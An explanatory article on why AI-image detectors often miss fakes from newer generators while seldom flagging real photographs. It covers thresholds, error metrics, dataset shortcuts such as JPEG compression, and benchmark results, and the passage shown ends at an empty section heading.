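# Why deepfake detectors miss images from new generators while rarely flagging real photographs, and how far practitioners can trust them

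## How an AI-image detector reaches a verdict and how its errors are counted

An AI-image detector is a program that takes a picture and returns a verdict of real or fake, usually with a score. A fake here is any image that AI generated or partly altered. Content moderators, news verification desks and investigators use detectors when a picture has neither reliable metadata nor a signed record of its origin, as often happens on social media and messaging apps.

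These programs tend to miss many fakes from new generators while flagging few real images. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors on human artworks and the output of two older image generators. They then tested the detectors on 10,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a newer generator not used in training, and 10,000 human artworks held back from training. The best detector wrongly flagged 19 of the human works and missed 4,324 of the fakes. It had missed only about 0.3% of unseen images from the two older generators. Another detector missed 54% of the new fakes and flagged under 4% of the human works.

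Those were artworks, but photographs give similar results. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 deliberately difficult images. The commercial service Hive flagged none of the 21 authentic photographs and caught 24 of the 79 fakes.

### From a picture to a verdict

The best detector in the artwork experiment is simple enough to follow from end to end. Thakur and colleagues started with 105,000 labelled images: 35,000 by human artists, labelled 0, and 70,000 by the two generators, labelled 1. They shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels and passed it through CLIP, a large neural network that had already learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns a picture into a list of 768 numbers, which reflect its content and style more than its fine texture. The researchers left CLIP as it was and trained only one small layer on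 top, which multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

z = w · x + b

Here x is the list of numbers, w the list of weights and b a constant. The sum z is the logit, the detector's raw output, and it can take any value, positive or negative. A fixed function, the sigmoid, then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of −3 gives 0.05.

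Training adjusts the weights to lower a penalty called cross-entropy, which is −log(score) for a fake and −log(1 − score) for a real image. The penalty for a fake is 0.11 if it scores 0.9 and 2.3 if it scores 0.1. Repeated passes through the data push the scores of the training fakes towards 1 and those of the real training images towards 0. Fakes outnumbered human works two to one, so the researchers doubled the penalty for each human work. The penalty is calculated only from training images, so it doesn't directly determine what score a fake from another generator will get.

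The last step is to compare the score with a threshold. Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated*, give the usual rule, which is to call an image fake if its score exceeds 0.5 or, equivalently, if its logit is above zero. Thakur and colleagues instead tested 99 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99 on a separate set of 15,000 images and kept the one that gave the fewest errors, weighting fakes and human works equally. This gave 0.50 for the CLIP detector and 0.58 for one of the others. They fixed these values before introducing the new generator, just as a deployed tool's threshold would be set before future generators appeared.

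A threshold can also be set from real images alone. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) describes a detector that sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for a reference set of real images, so about 5% of that set scores above it. On one collection of generated images, a fixed threshold caught 17.8%, while three thresholds set from different reference sets caught between 25.6% and 39.0% and flagged 0.8% to 1.9% of real images. Moving the threshold changes which images are flagged but not how the detector ranks them, so the choice of threshold depends on which errors users are willing to accept. Thakur and colleagues suggest that fraud screeners might accept more false alarms to miss fewer fakes, and that a service attributing artworks might want the opposite.

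Users of finished detectors see little of how a verdict is reached. Sightengine's developer documentation, *ai generated image detection*, describes the output as a number between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning more confidence that AI generated the image. Hive's *Image and Video Detection* describes a deepfake model that finds each face in a picture, scores the faces separately and returns the highest score. Scores from different tools can mislead because they follow different conventions. Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) tested three free classifiers in *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* and found that DecopyAI and FaceOnLive report an estimated probability of manipulation, while Bitmind reports confidence in its own verdict. A Bitmind score of 95% beside the word "real" therefore corresponds to about 5% on the other two tools' scale. Any of these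 scores may not behave like a true probability.

### Where the fakes come from

Detectors have to deal with several quite different kinds of fake.

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) dominated image synthesis until about 2021. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them from real ones. Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, start from random noise and remove it step by step to produce an image that matches a text prompt. Both synthesise the whole image.

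A face swap replaces only the face in a genuine picture, so most of the image's statistics remain authentic. Avatar services such as HeyGen generate a synthetic likeness of a person and composite it into a scene. Local AI edits, like those now built into phones, alter a small region of a real photograph. Deshmukh and colleagues call these edits the hardest kind in their collection, because a score for the whole image mostly reflects the untouched part.

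A detector's accuracy on one kind of generated image is a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Rettinger and colleagues tested three classifiers on ten HeyGen images, and all three missed every one. DecopyAI missed none of the ten images from StyleGAN3, a GAN. Ten images is a small sample, but a gap between 0% and 100% is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector checks 100 fakes and 100 real images. It flags 30 of the fakes and 2 of the real images, so it misses 70 fakes and correctly accepts 98 real images. Researchers summarise these four counts in several ways.

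| Measure | What it is | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of fakes that the detector flags | 30 / 100 = 30% |
| Specificity | Share of real images that it accepts | 98 / 100 = 98% |
| False-positive rate | Share of real images that it flags (one minus specificity) | 2 / 100 = 2% |
| Precision | Share of flagged images that are fake | 30 / 32 = 94% |
| Accuracy | Share of all images with a correct verdict | 128 / 200 = 64% |
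| Balanced accuracy | Average of recall and specificity | (30% + 98%) / 2 = 64% |
| AUC | Probability that a random fake scores higher than a random real image | Depends on the scores; between 0.29 and 0.99 |

Someone selling this detector could truthfully quote its 98% specificity or 94% precision, but neither figure includes the 70 fakes it missed. Specificity is calculated only from real images, and precision only from images the detector flagged. A detector that caught one fake out of 100 and flagged no real images would have perfect specificity and perfect precision. DecopyAI showed a similar but less extreme pattern in the test by Rettinger and colleagues, with 93% specificity and 91% precision even though it missed 52% of the fakes.

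Accuracy does count missed fakes, but it also depends on the mix of images. On 20 fakes and 180 real images, the same detector's accuracy rises to 91%, though it still catches only 30% of fakes. When most images are fake, accuracy instead favours detectors that flag too many. In the collection that Deshmukh and colleagues built, a program that flagged every picture would score 79%. One open-source detector flagged all 79 fakes and 19 of the 21 real photographs, for an accuracy of 81%, while Hive scored 45% on the same images. Detectors commonly err towards "real", but some, like this open-source one, err towards "fake". Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the mix, and it equals plain accuracy in the table because the two classes there are the same size. It still combines two very different errors into one number, so recall and specificity are best read side by side.

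Hive wrongly flagged no real photographs, but it was tested on only 21. A tool that wrongly flags one real photograph in eight would still have about a 6% chance of making no errors on a sample that small.

Unlike the other measures, AUC does not depend on the threshold. It compares every fake with every real image and gives the share of pairs in which the fake scores higher. The example has 10,000 pairs. In 2,940 of them (30 × 98), the fake scored above the threshold and the real image below it, so the order is certainly right. In 140 (70 × 2), it is certainly wrong. The verdicts don't determine the order of the other 6,920 pairs, so the same table is consistent with an AUC anywhere from 0.29 to 0.99. A detector can therefore rank nearly every fake above nearly every real image and still miss 70% of the fakes, if most images in both groups score below 0.5.

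A detector can have a fairly high AUC and still miss most fakes. On the hardest images in *REALIS*, a benchmark of 1.43 million images (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), the detector LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the fakes, because almost every image, real or fake, scored below the threshold. Hive's AUC in the VendorBench test was 0.90, and the CLIP detector's AUC on the new generator was 0.966. When AUC is high and recall is low, lowering the threshold could recover many of the missed fakes, but no threshold will help when AUC is near 0.5, because the detector then ranks images no better than chance. A more direct way to compare detectors is to measure their recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%. The *GenAI Image Discriminators Evalplan* (2025), a plan for evaluating image detectors from the US standards institute NIST, includes a measure of this type.

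### What changes between training and use

A detector that does well in the laboratory can fail later because the new images differ from those it was trained on, a problem researchers call domain shift. The new images may come from a different generator, show different subject matter or have been processed differently.

In the artwork experiment, Thakur and colleagues tried to change only the generator. They ran captioning software on each of the 10,000 held-back human works, added the art style and title, and gave the resulting prompts to Stable Diffusion 3.5. Because the fakes matched the human works in subject and style, the sharp drop in recall most likely comes from the generator. The size of the drop still varied with style. Averaged over the five detectors, recall was 76% for images in the style of Japanese woodblock prints and 34% for Realism, the style nearest to photography.

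A detector can fail even without a new generator if it has learned to rely on subject matter. In *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on photographs of cats and generated images of dogs, then tested it on photographs of dogs and generated images of cats. Performance dropped sharply because the classifier had in large part learned to tell cats from dogs. The experiment was deliberately extreme, but any training set whose real and fake images show different subjects risks a milder version of the same problem.

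Processing is anything done to an image file after it is made, such as cropping, resizing, compression or blurring. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Boulila, Qu and Li, 2026) describes a challenge that applied 36 such transformations to images from 42 generators, because pictures in circulation have usually undergone at least one of them. File formats can also introduce a false cue during training. *Beyond Semantic Features* (2025) notes that generated images in public datasets are typically PNG files, while real ones often show traces of JPEG compression. A detector trained on such data may learn to associate JPEG compression with real pictures, and a fake re-saved as a JPEG would then resemble one.

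The pattern of few false alarms and many misses arises mainly with new generators. A new generator changes the fakes but not the real photographs, so recall can drop a long way while there is no particular reason for specificity to fall. Compression and resizing, by contrast, affect both real and fake images. When Gushchin and colleagues put their images through chains of such transformations, average AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.60, and conventional detectors generally made more errors of both kinds. Repeated JPEG compression mainly added misses, while compression by neural networks mainly added false alarms. In their data, average AUC varied by about 0.31 between generators but only 0.05 between types of content.

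However, images from new generators are not always harder to detect. Gushchin and colleagues trained their own detectors on images from 19 generators, and on the main test set these detectors ranked fakes from unseen generators almost as well as fakes from familiar ones (an average AUC of 0.853 against 0.865). They did much worse on particular generators, above all Kandinsky 5, where the average AUC fell to 0.64. Presumably, detection gets harder the further a generator's traces depart from those in the training data, and a broad training set makes a large departure less likely without ruling it out.

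## Theory: why an image from an unfamiliar generator is scored as real

A detector trains on real and fake images, and training rewards the use of any feature that separates them. If the fakes share a trace that the real images lack, the detector can label every image without that trace as real, without learning what real photographs look like. A new generator leaves different traces, so the detector labels its images as real too. Several research groups have proposed versions of this explanation. A rival explanation is that the errors come from accidents in how researchers assemble the training images.

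### "Real" as a catch-all class

The usual version of this explanation comes from *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023). They examined CNNSpot, a detector that another group had trained on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 fakes from ProGAN, an early GAN. CNNSpot classified about 99% of real images as real in every test. It flagged around 60% of the fakes from two other GANs, but only 3% to 5% of those from two diffusion models and from DALL-E, a text-to-image model.

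On an equal mix of real images and diffusion fakes, that gives an accuracy of about 51%, close to what random guessing would achieve. But CNNSpot labelled almost every image as real, whereas random guessing would flag half of the real images as fake.

Ojha and colleagues then looked at the output of the network's last internal layer, the list of numbers from which it calculates the logit. They used this output to plot four groups of images: ProGAN fakes, the photographs used to train ProGAN, fakes from a diffusion model, and the photographs used to train that model. The ProGAN fakes formed one tight cluster, and the other three groups mixed together in a second, looser one. They called the real class a "sink class", a catch-all for everything without ProGAN-like traces.

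They also made the traces visible. Subtracting a blurred copy from an image leaves its fine texture, and a Fourier transform of the average texture of 2,000 images shows any repeating pattern. Some GANs left a distinct repeating pattern, but diffusion models did not, and in this respect their images resembled real photographs. That would explain why CNNSpot partly worked on other GANs and failed on diffusion models. The researchers hypothesize that the network could reduce its training error just by checking for the GAN pattern, so it learned little about real photographs.

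The cross-entropy loss makes it plausible that a detector learns little beyond a single trace of its training generators. Each training image pushes on its own logit with a strength equal to its label minus its score. A fake, labeled 1, pushes with a strength of 0.5 if it scores 0.5 at the start of training, but only 0.01 once it scores 0.99. Once a single trace separates the fakes from the real photographs, little error remains for the network to learn from.

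More recent experiments by Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) show the same behaviour. For *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, they trained 40 classifiers, each on real images and the output of a single generator. The classifiers accepted most real images, but their recall on fakes from other generators was often close to zero. The researchers argue that a classifier with no default label would flag about half of the unfamiliar fakes, and one that had learned a general measure of realism would flag more. Their classifiers trained on features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network, did generalise in this way. The 40 classifiers are an extreme case because the researchers wanted each one tuned to a single generator, and even so, some transferred to other generators better than others.

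### Why the fakes are easier to learn

In *Orthogonal Subspace Decomposition for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a standard network on a dataset of manipulated faces and tracked the training loss separately for real and fake images. Within a few training steps, the loss for fakes had almost vanished, while the loss for real images was about 100 times larger. They attribute this to training sets containing only a few kinds of fake, each very uniform, whereas real images vary widely.

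They also measured how many independent directions of variation the network used to describe images, and found that two captured all the variation. With so few directions, the network has little room to represent a new kind of fake. A plot of its features again showed the familiar fakes in one cluster and everything else in another. The same thing happened when the researchers retrained all of CLIP, so a richer starting network does not help if training can overwrite the features it started with.

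The clusters are stronger evidence than the unequal penalties for why detectors tend to mistake fakes for real images, because they show where unfamiliar fakes end up. The penalties don't explain this by themselves, since a high penalty on real images early in training means, if anything, that the network still rates them too likely to be fake.

Ojha and colleagues proposed freezing CLIP and training only a small layer on top, so that training could not narrow CLIP's features to fit the known fakes. The best detector in the artwork experiment described earlier works this way but still missed 43% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Freezing the features evidently reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

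### Misleading evidence of a real photograph

In the simplest version of the catch-all account, a detector holds no positive evidence that an image is real. Rajan and Lee (2025), in *Stay-Positive*, found that detectors often do hold such evidence and that it can be wrong. The networks they studied calculate the logit as a weighted sum, as in the formula z = w · x + b, and every feature in x is zero or positive. The sign of a weight therefore shows which way its feature pushes the verdict, and the logit splits into two parts:

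z = F + R + b

F is the sum of the terms with positive weights, which push the score towards "fake", and R is the sum of the terms with negative weights, which push it towards "real". F shrinks for images from a new generator because they lack the familiar traces. Rajan and Lee showed that R can grow at the same time.

They tested a detector trained on images from latent diffusion models. These models contain an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Older autoencoders lose fine details such as lettering, while the one in FLUX, a newer model, preserves more of them. The researchers passed the same 3,000 photographs through an older autoencoder and through FLUX's. The FLUX versions had a much smaller F, and many had a stronger R. The detector had apparently learned to treat fine detail as a sign of a real photograph, and images from newer generators have more of it.

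Retraining only the detector's last layer, on the same data and with no negative weights allowed, raised average precision on FLUX images from 57% to 99%. Average precision measures how well a detector ranks fakes above real images, and a random ranking would have scored about 33% on this mix. So the network's features already contained usable traces of FLUX, but the supposed evidence that the images were real had outweighed them. A second detector improved less, from 81% to 91%.

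The same arithmetic helps to explain why partly altered photographs are hard to detect. On real photographs in which AI had repainted about half the pixels, the original detector's average precision was 6%, barely above the 5% expected from a random ranking. The retrained version reached 97%. In the original detector, the genuine half of each picture contributed to R and cancelled the evidence from the repainted half.

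### Why a threshold of zero stops being the best one

Yang and colleagues express the problem in terms of probability. Write p_train(x | fake) for how probable an image x is among the training fakes, p_train(x | real) for how probable it is among the real training images, and π_train for the share of fakes in the training set. A detector that minimises cross-entropy perfectly gives the logit

z(x) = log [p_train(x | fake) / p_train(x | real)] + log [π_train / (1 − π_train)]

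If the training set has equal numbers of real and fake images, the second term is zero. The logit is then positive if the image is more typical of the training fakes than of the real training images, and negative if it is more typical of the real ones.

In use, the fakes come from other generators and may make up a different share of the images. The rule that gives the fewest errors has the same form but uses the new probabilities. It flags an image if

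log [p_use(x | fake) / p_use(x | real)] + log [π_use / (1 − π_use)] > 0

The difference between the left side of this rule and the detector's logit is a correction term, Δ(x):

Δ(x) = log [p_use(x | fake) / p_train(x | fake)] − log [p_use(x | real) / p_train(x | real)] + log [π_use (1 − π_train) / (π_train (1 − π_use))]

The best rule is therefore to flag an image if z(x) + Δ(x) > 0, or equivalently if z(x) > −Δ(x). A threshold of zero is right only where Δ(x) is zero.

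Yang and colleagues then make two main assumptions. They assume that real images stay the same between training and use, which removes the middle term. They also assume that the first term is roughly constant across the new fakes, because each generator's images deviate from the old ones in a consistent way. The last term is constant because it depends only on the two shares of fakes. The correction therefore reduces to a single number, and moving the threshold by that amount corrects the rule without retraining the detector.

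An image typical of a new generator but rare among the training fakes has a large positive first term, so the threshold should drop below zero. This fits the catch-all account, but the formula alone does not predict that new fakes will get negative logits. An image can be improbable among both the training fakes and the real training images, and the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be above or below one. An actual network was also trained on few such images, so it can only extrapolate. Experiments, rather than the formula, show that it usually scores them as real.

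### A worked example

Suppose a detector's logits for each kind of image follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The mean logit is −4 for real images, +4 for familiar fakes and −1 for fakes from a new generator. The last row of the table adds a second new generator, whose images have the same distribution of logits as real ones.

| Images | Mean logit | Flagged at threshold 0 | Flagged at threshold −2.5 | AUC against real images |
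|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | −4 | 2.3% | 22.7% | – |
| Familiar fakes | +4 | 97.7% | 99.9% | 0.998 |
| New fakes | −1 | 30.9% | 77.3% | 0.86 |
| New fakes that score like real images | −4 | 2.3% | 22.7% | 0.50 |

At the usual threshold, the detector correctly identifies 97.7% of real images and 97.7% of fakes from familiar generators, but only 31% of fakes from new ones. Its AUC on the new fakes is still 0.86, which means it usually scores a new fake higher than a real image. A typical new fake scores 0.27 and a typical real image 0.02, but the detector calls both real because the threshold is too high for the new fakes.

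Moving the threshold to −2.5, halfway between the two means, gives 77% for both specificity and recall, but it raises false alarms tenfold, from 2.3% to 22.7% of real images. A user who could tolerate false alarms on only 5% of real images would set the threshold at about −0.7 and catch 44% of the new fakes. The detector is also worse at ranking the new fakes above real images than it was with familiar fakes, for which AUC was 0.998, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

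For the second new generator, the detector's scores no longer rank fakes above real images. Lowering the threshold catches more of the fakes, but it flags real images at the same rate as fakes.

The threshold that minimises total errors also depends on how common fakes are. It is −2.5 when half of the images are fake. If only 10% are fake, the last term of the correction raises it to about +0.4, slightly above the default, and the detector then catches only 24% of the new fakes. For someone who checks mostly genuine pictures, the default may therefore be close to the threshold with the fewest errors, even though it misses most fakes.

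### Do the assumptions hold?

The assumption of a constant shift cannot be exactly true of a generator that leaves new traces. If every new fake were more probable than before by the same factor, the old generators would already have been producing such images, only less often. But a single threshold is still the best rule as long as a higher logit always means that an image is more likely to be fake. This holds in the worked example, even though the correction calculated from the three bell curves is 6.9 at a logit of −4 and 3.1 at a logit of −1.

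That weaker condition holds for some combinations of detector and generator but not others. Yang and colleagues used 100 labelled images to choose a new threshold for detectors trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4. For the detector RINE on images from GLIDE, an older diffusion model, accuracy rose from 53% to 97%, so the misplaced threshold had caused almost all of the failure. For CNNSpot on images from VQDM, another diffusion model, accuracy rose only from 50% to 51%. They also tested nine detectors on Chameleon, a collection of fakes that human judges had taken for photographs. The logits of real and fake images overlapped heavily, and even with a new threshold every detector stayed below 68% accuracy, compared with about 57% for calling every image real.

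In *LAION-Mobile*, von Stryk and Keuper (2026) tested twelve detectors on a sample from the NTIRE 2026 challenge. Five had an AUC below 0.5, meaning that fakes tended to get lower fakeness scores than real images. Missing traces can't explain this, because fakes that only lacked them would score about the same as real images and give an AUC near 0.5. The detectors must have treated some feature, such as the fine detail in Rajan and Lee's experiment, as a sign that an image was real, and that feature must have been more common in the fakes.

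The same study tests the assumption that real images stay the same. von Stryk and Keuper collected 9,115 smartphone photographs from the web and measured each detector's false alarms at two thresholds. Each threshold was set where misses and false alarms were equally common on a reference set, one containing ProGAN fakes and the other the NTIRE images. The detector that Ojha and colleagues built on frozen CLIP features flagged 0.2% of the phone photographs at the ProGAN threshold and 39% at the NTIRE threshold.

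Most of the 39% comes from that detector's poor ranking of real and fake images, not from phone photographs looking especially fake to it. Its AUC on the NTIRE images was only 0.60. If its scores are bell-shaped, an equal-error threshold would flag about 43% of NTIRE's own real images. By the same estimate, Effort, the detector that Yan and colleagues designed, should flag about 53% of NTIRE's real images, but it flagged 91% of the phone photographs. CNNSpot should flag about 52% of NTIRE's real images, but it flagged 17% of the phone photographs. Real images from a new source can evidently shift a detector's scores in either direction.

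Phones now process pictures with neural networks, which could make real photographs look more like fakes. When the researchers compared phones with heavy processing to phones with none, two detectors had more false alarms on the heavily processed photographs, four had fewer and six showed no clear difference. But almost none of the pictures came from phones released after 2020, so the effect of the newest cameras is still unknown.

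### The rival account: accidents of the dataset

Detectors may also learn differences unrelated to image generation, such as the file-format cue mentioned earlier. In all six datasets that Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues examined in *Fake or JPEG?* (2024), JPEG compression was common among the real images and absent from the fakes.

To test whether detectors relied on this difference, researchers compressed the fakes in GenImage, a large benchmark. Even light compression made recall fall steeply, while precision stayed close to 100%. Compression might have destroyed the generators' traces, so they repeated the test on real portraits, which have no such traces. A detector trained on Midjourney fakes classified 80% of the uncompressed portraits as real, 95% after light compression and 100% after heavier compression. The detector was therefore treating compression itself as a sign of a real photograph.

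The detectors also used image size as a shortcut. Each generator in the benchmark produces images of a fixed size, while photographs come in many sizes, and shrinking them all to fit the detector leaves marks that depend on the original dimensions. The detectors made more errors on real images that were close in size to the fakes they had trained on. When Grommelt and colleagues matched compression and size across real and fake images and retrained the detectors, average accuracy across generators rose from 72% to 83% for one type of network and from 74% to 86% for another. Shortcuts had therefore caused much, but not all, of the failure on unseen generators.

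Shortcuts can also determine whether a detector tends to miss fakes or flag real photographs. In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) trained the same CLIP-based classifier three times on 800 photographs and 800 matching fakes from FLUX, changing only the compression of the training images. They then compressed test images to various degrees and measured the average change in score.

| Training images | Change for real images | Change for fakes |
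|---|---|---|
| Both classes compressed at random | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Only real images compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 |
| Only fakes compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 |

In the first version, compression makes the classes slightly harder to separate but favours neither verdict. The second version biases the detector towards calling compressed images "real", whether they are real or fake, so it misses fakes. The third biases it towards calling them "fake", which produces false alarms. Public datasets mostly resemble the second version, and social media platforms routinely compress uploads, so this account predicts misses, as the catch-all account does. Unlike the catch-all account, it also predicts that the detector will tend to flag uncompressed photographs.

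Ricker and colleagues tested six published detectors and found such biases in all of them. Even careful users of a dataset can overlook the cause. Rajan and Lee traced one case to a photograph collection whose creators had compressed the images as WebP and then saved them as PNG files, so the file type did not reveal the compression. Detectors trained on that collection tended to mistake WebP-compressed fakes for real images.

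The two explanations are hard to separate once a detector has failed. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test set in which all real images share one JPEG compression setting and all fakes share another, so a program could tell them apart from the file headers alone. Detectors that had done well on this set collapsed on new data. This could be because they had lost a compression cue or because what they had learned about fakes did not transfer.

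Rajan and Lee's autoencoder experiment gives clearer evidence that generator traces themselves matter. Both sets of fakes came from the same photographs, so differences in subject matter or in the photographs' earlier compression cannot explain why the detector responded differently to the two sets. The accounts are compatible, since a network can learn both a generator's traces and a file-format cue.

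### When to expect false alarms instead

Making "fake" the catch-all class should lead a detector to score unfamiliar images as fake instead of real. Dhakal, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *SimLBR*, try to do this by drawing a tight boundary around real images. During training they take the features of a real photograph, mix in a smaller portion of a fake's features and label the result fake. This teaches the detector to reject even slightly contaminated photographs, in the hope that it will also reject images from generators it has never seen. They argue for this design because photographs change more slowly than generators. They think learning from real images alone is not enough, because a convincing fake can fall within the normal range of photographs.

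A detector like this should have trouble with unusual real images. Zhang and colleagues built one that compares small regions of a picture with those of clean reference photographs, and ranked 50,000 real images by its score. The images it scored as most fake included an impressionist painting of a cat and heavily processed photographs. *Déjà VAE* (2026) includes a direct check for this weakness, which is to blur real photographs, save them again and count how many the detector flags. The paper describes a detector that fails as "penalising image quality, not generation".

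False alarms can also come from cues that a detector wrongly associates with fakes. After Rajan and Lee stopped their detector's last layer from using any evidence that an image is real, enlarging a genuine photograph still raised its fake score. Gushchin and colleagues found that Effort, a method designed to keep detectors from overfitting to known fakes, flagged more than half of the real images in REALIS as fake at the default threshold.

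## Benchmark experiments with generators the detectors had not seen

If detectors treat "real" as a catch-all class, images from a new generator should lower recall and leave specificity about the same. Researchers can check this by testing a trained detector, unchanged, on images from several generators. Ideally, the real images stay the same and the fakes match them in subject, size and file format, so that only the generator can explain a change in the results. Few experiments meet all of these conditions.

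Wang and colleagues established this type of test in 2020 with ForenSynths, a collection of 362,000 real images and 362,000 fakes from 11 generators of the GAN era. CNNSpot, the ProGAN-trained detector discussed earlier, comes from the same work. GenImage followed in 2023 with about 2.7 million images. Half came from eight generators, mostly diffusion models and all from 2022 or earlier. The benchmark also added tests on blurred, compressed and shrunken copies.

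### Recall falls while false alarms stay level

REALIS comes closest to the ideal design. Gushchin and colleagues started with 13 million web images and kept 2.9 million after removing duplicates, watermarked pictures, small files and cluttered scenes. A vision-language model described each picture, and a language model condensed the description into a prompt of about 35 to 50 words. They gave each prompt to three or four generators chosen at random from 42, without rewording it to suit any of them. They then applied the same limits on brightness, complexity and quality to real and fake images to remove possible shortcuts for detectors.

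The detectors' training set contains images from 19 of the generators. A validation set and a test set each contain images from ten generators, five of which are also in the training set. The hardest set, called Expert, contains images from 16 generators, none of which are in the training set. Nine of the 16 are proprietary, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2.

For Expert, the researchers also estimated how common real and generated images are in the neighbourhood of each picture, judging by subject, composition and quality. They kept a picture x only if

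|log [p_real(x) / p_generated(x)]| ≤ 0.5

This means neither class is more than about 1.65 times as common as the other among similar pictures. A detector that relied on subject matter or general quality would do little better than guessing on such images, though a detector could still find traces in the pixels.

At the usual threshold of 0.5, the retrained detectors gave these averages:

| Image set | Generators | Of these, in training | Recall | False-positive rate |
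|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 10 | 5 | 72.1% | 16% |
| Test | 10 | 5 | 69.3% | 16% |
| Expert | 16 | 0 | 44.7% | 16% |

The false-positive rate stayed level even though the researchers picked the real images in Expert for their resemblance to generated ones. Almost all the decline in performance came from missed fakes. Recall was slightly lower for proprietary generators (41.9%) than for open-source ones (48.3%).

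The drop reflects more than the absence of the Expert generators from the training data, because these detectors ranked fakes from unseen generators almost as well as fakes from familiar ones on the main test set. The Expert generators are also newer and make better pictures. While building the set, Gushchin and colleagues tracked the average AUC of a group of detectors without retraining them. Matching real and fake images lowered it from 0.826 to 0.809, restricting the set to the strongest generators lowered it to 0.723, and a final quality filter lowered it to 0.716. Most of the added difficulty therefore came from the choice of generators.

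Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced the AIGIBench benchmark in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*. It is less tightly controlled but gives recall and specificity for each detector and generator. The team retrained 11 detectors on 144,000 images of cars, cats, chairs and horses, with fakes from ProGAN and Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tested them on 25 collections, each with equal numbers of real and fake images. Only one collection's fakes came from a generator used in training. The table shows averages over all 25 collections for seven of the detectors, and their recall on three collections: FLUX.1-dev and DALL-E 3, which generate whole images from text, and SimSwap, which swaps faces.

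| Detector | Average specificity | Average recall | Recall, FLUX.1-dev | Recall, DALL-E 3 | Recall, SimSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 98.2% | 11.6% | 16.3% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| SAFE | 96.8% | 63.0% | 99.8% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.7% | 27.9% | 69.1% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| LaDeDa | 91.7% | 54.9% | 99.3% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| AIDE | 88.1% | 67.0% | 90.0% | 24.5% | 21.5% |
| Frozen CLIP features | 73.3% | 71.5% | 86.6% | 75.2% | 8.6% |
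| FreqNet | 65.9% | 66.4% | 92.4% | 68.2% | 0.6% |

SAFE had the highest overall accuracy of the 11 detectors. It caught nearly every FLUX image and almost no DALL-E 3 image, yet it correctly classified about 96% of the real images in both collections as real. Someone who tested SAFE on FLUX alone would conclude that it generalises well, and could not predict its failure on DALL-E 3 from its specificity. Nine of the 11 detectors had an average specificity of at least 85%, but their average recall ranged from 12% to 67%.

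Face swaps were the hardest group to detect, which fits the earlier observation that most of a swapped picture is authentic. But AIGIBench compares generators under less controlled conditions than REALIS does. Its real images come from two face collections and a general photo collection, while its text-to-image fakes come from separately written prompts. Some of the gap between FLUX and DALL-E 3 could therefore reflect file formats or subject matter.

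### Detectors as their makers released them

Retraining every detector on the same images makes the comparison fair, but most moderators and investigators lack both the data and the expertise to do it. In *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 23 released versions of 16 detectors without retraining them, using a threshold of 0.5 and 12 datasets that included images from 291 generators.

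Average accuracy across all detectors fell from about 79% for generators released in 2020 and 2021 to 38% for those released in 2024. It was 87% for ProGAN, 73% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 24% for Midjourney v7, 21% for FLUX Dev and 18% for Firefly v4. Ren and colleagues do not report recall and specificity separately, but a detector that labels every image real would score 50% on an equal mix of real and fake images, so figures near 20% are most likely the share of each generator's fakes that the detectors flagged.

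Results depended heavily on the choice of detector, but no detector was best on every dataset. The rank correlation between detectors' results on pairs of datasets ranged from 0.01, which is almost no agreement, to 0.87. SAFE scored 99.8% on GenImage but 3.2% on a collection of images from thousands of generators. Training data seemed to matter more than design. Versions of AIDE that differed only in their training images scored 5% and 54% on one collection of images from recent generators.

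These results deserve less weight than those from REALIS and AIGIBench because the paper gives the best detector's average accuracy as 75.0% in one place and 78.0% in another, and not every detector was tested on every dataset. The general pattern is more credible than the exact numbers, because Gushchin and colleagues found similar failures when they compared released and retrained versions of the same detectors. The table gives AUC on GenImage and on the open-source part of Expert.

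| Detector | GenImage, released | Expert, released | GenImage, retrained | Expert, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| SAFE | 0.89 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| SPAI | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Frozen CLIP features | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| DRCT | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Effort | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

The released version of RINE separated GenImage's fakes from real images almost perfectly but did barely better than chance on Expert. Retraining on newer generators raised every AUC on Expert, even though the training data still included none of Expert's generators. It also made some detectors worse on GenImage, whose generators are older. The retrained detectors may only have learned to recognise a newer range of traces, in which case they will also become outdated.

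### Separating the generator from the content

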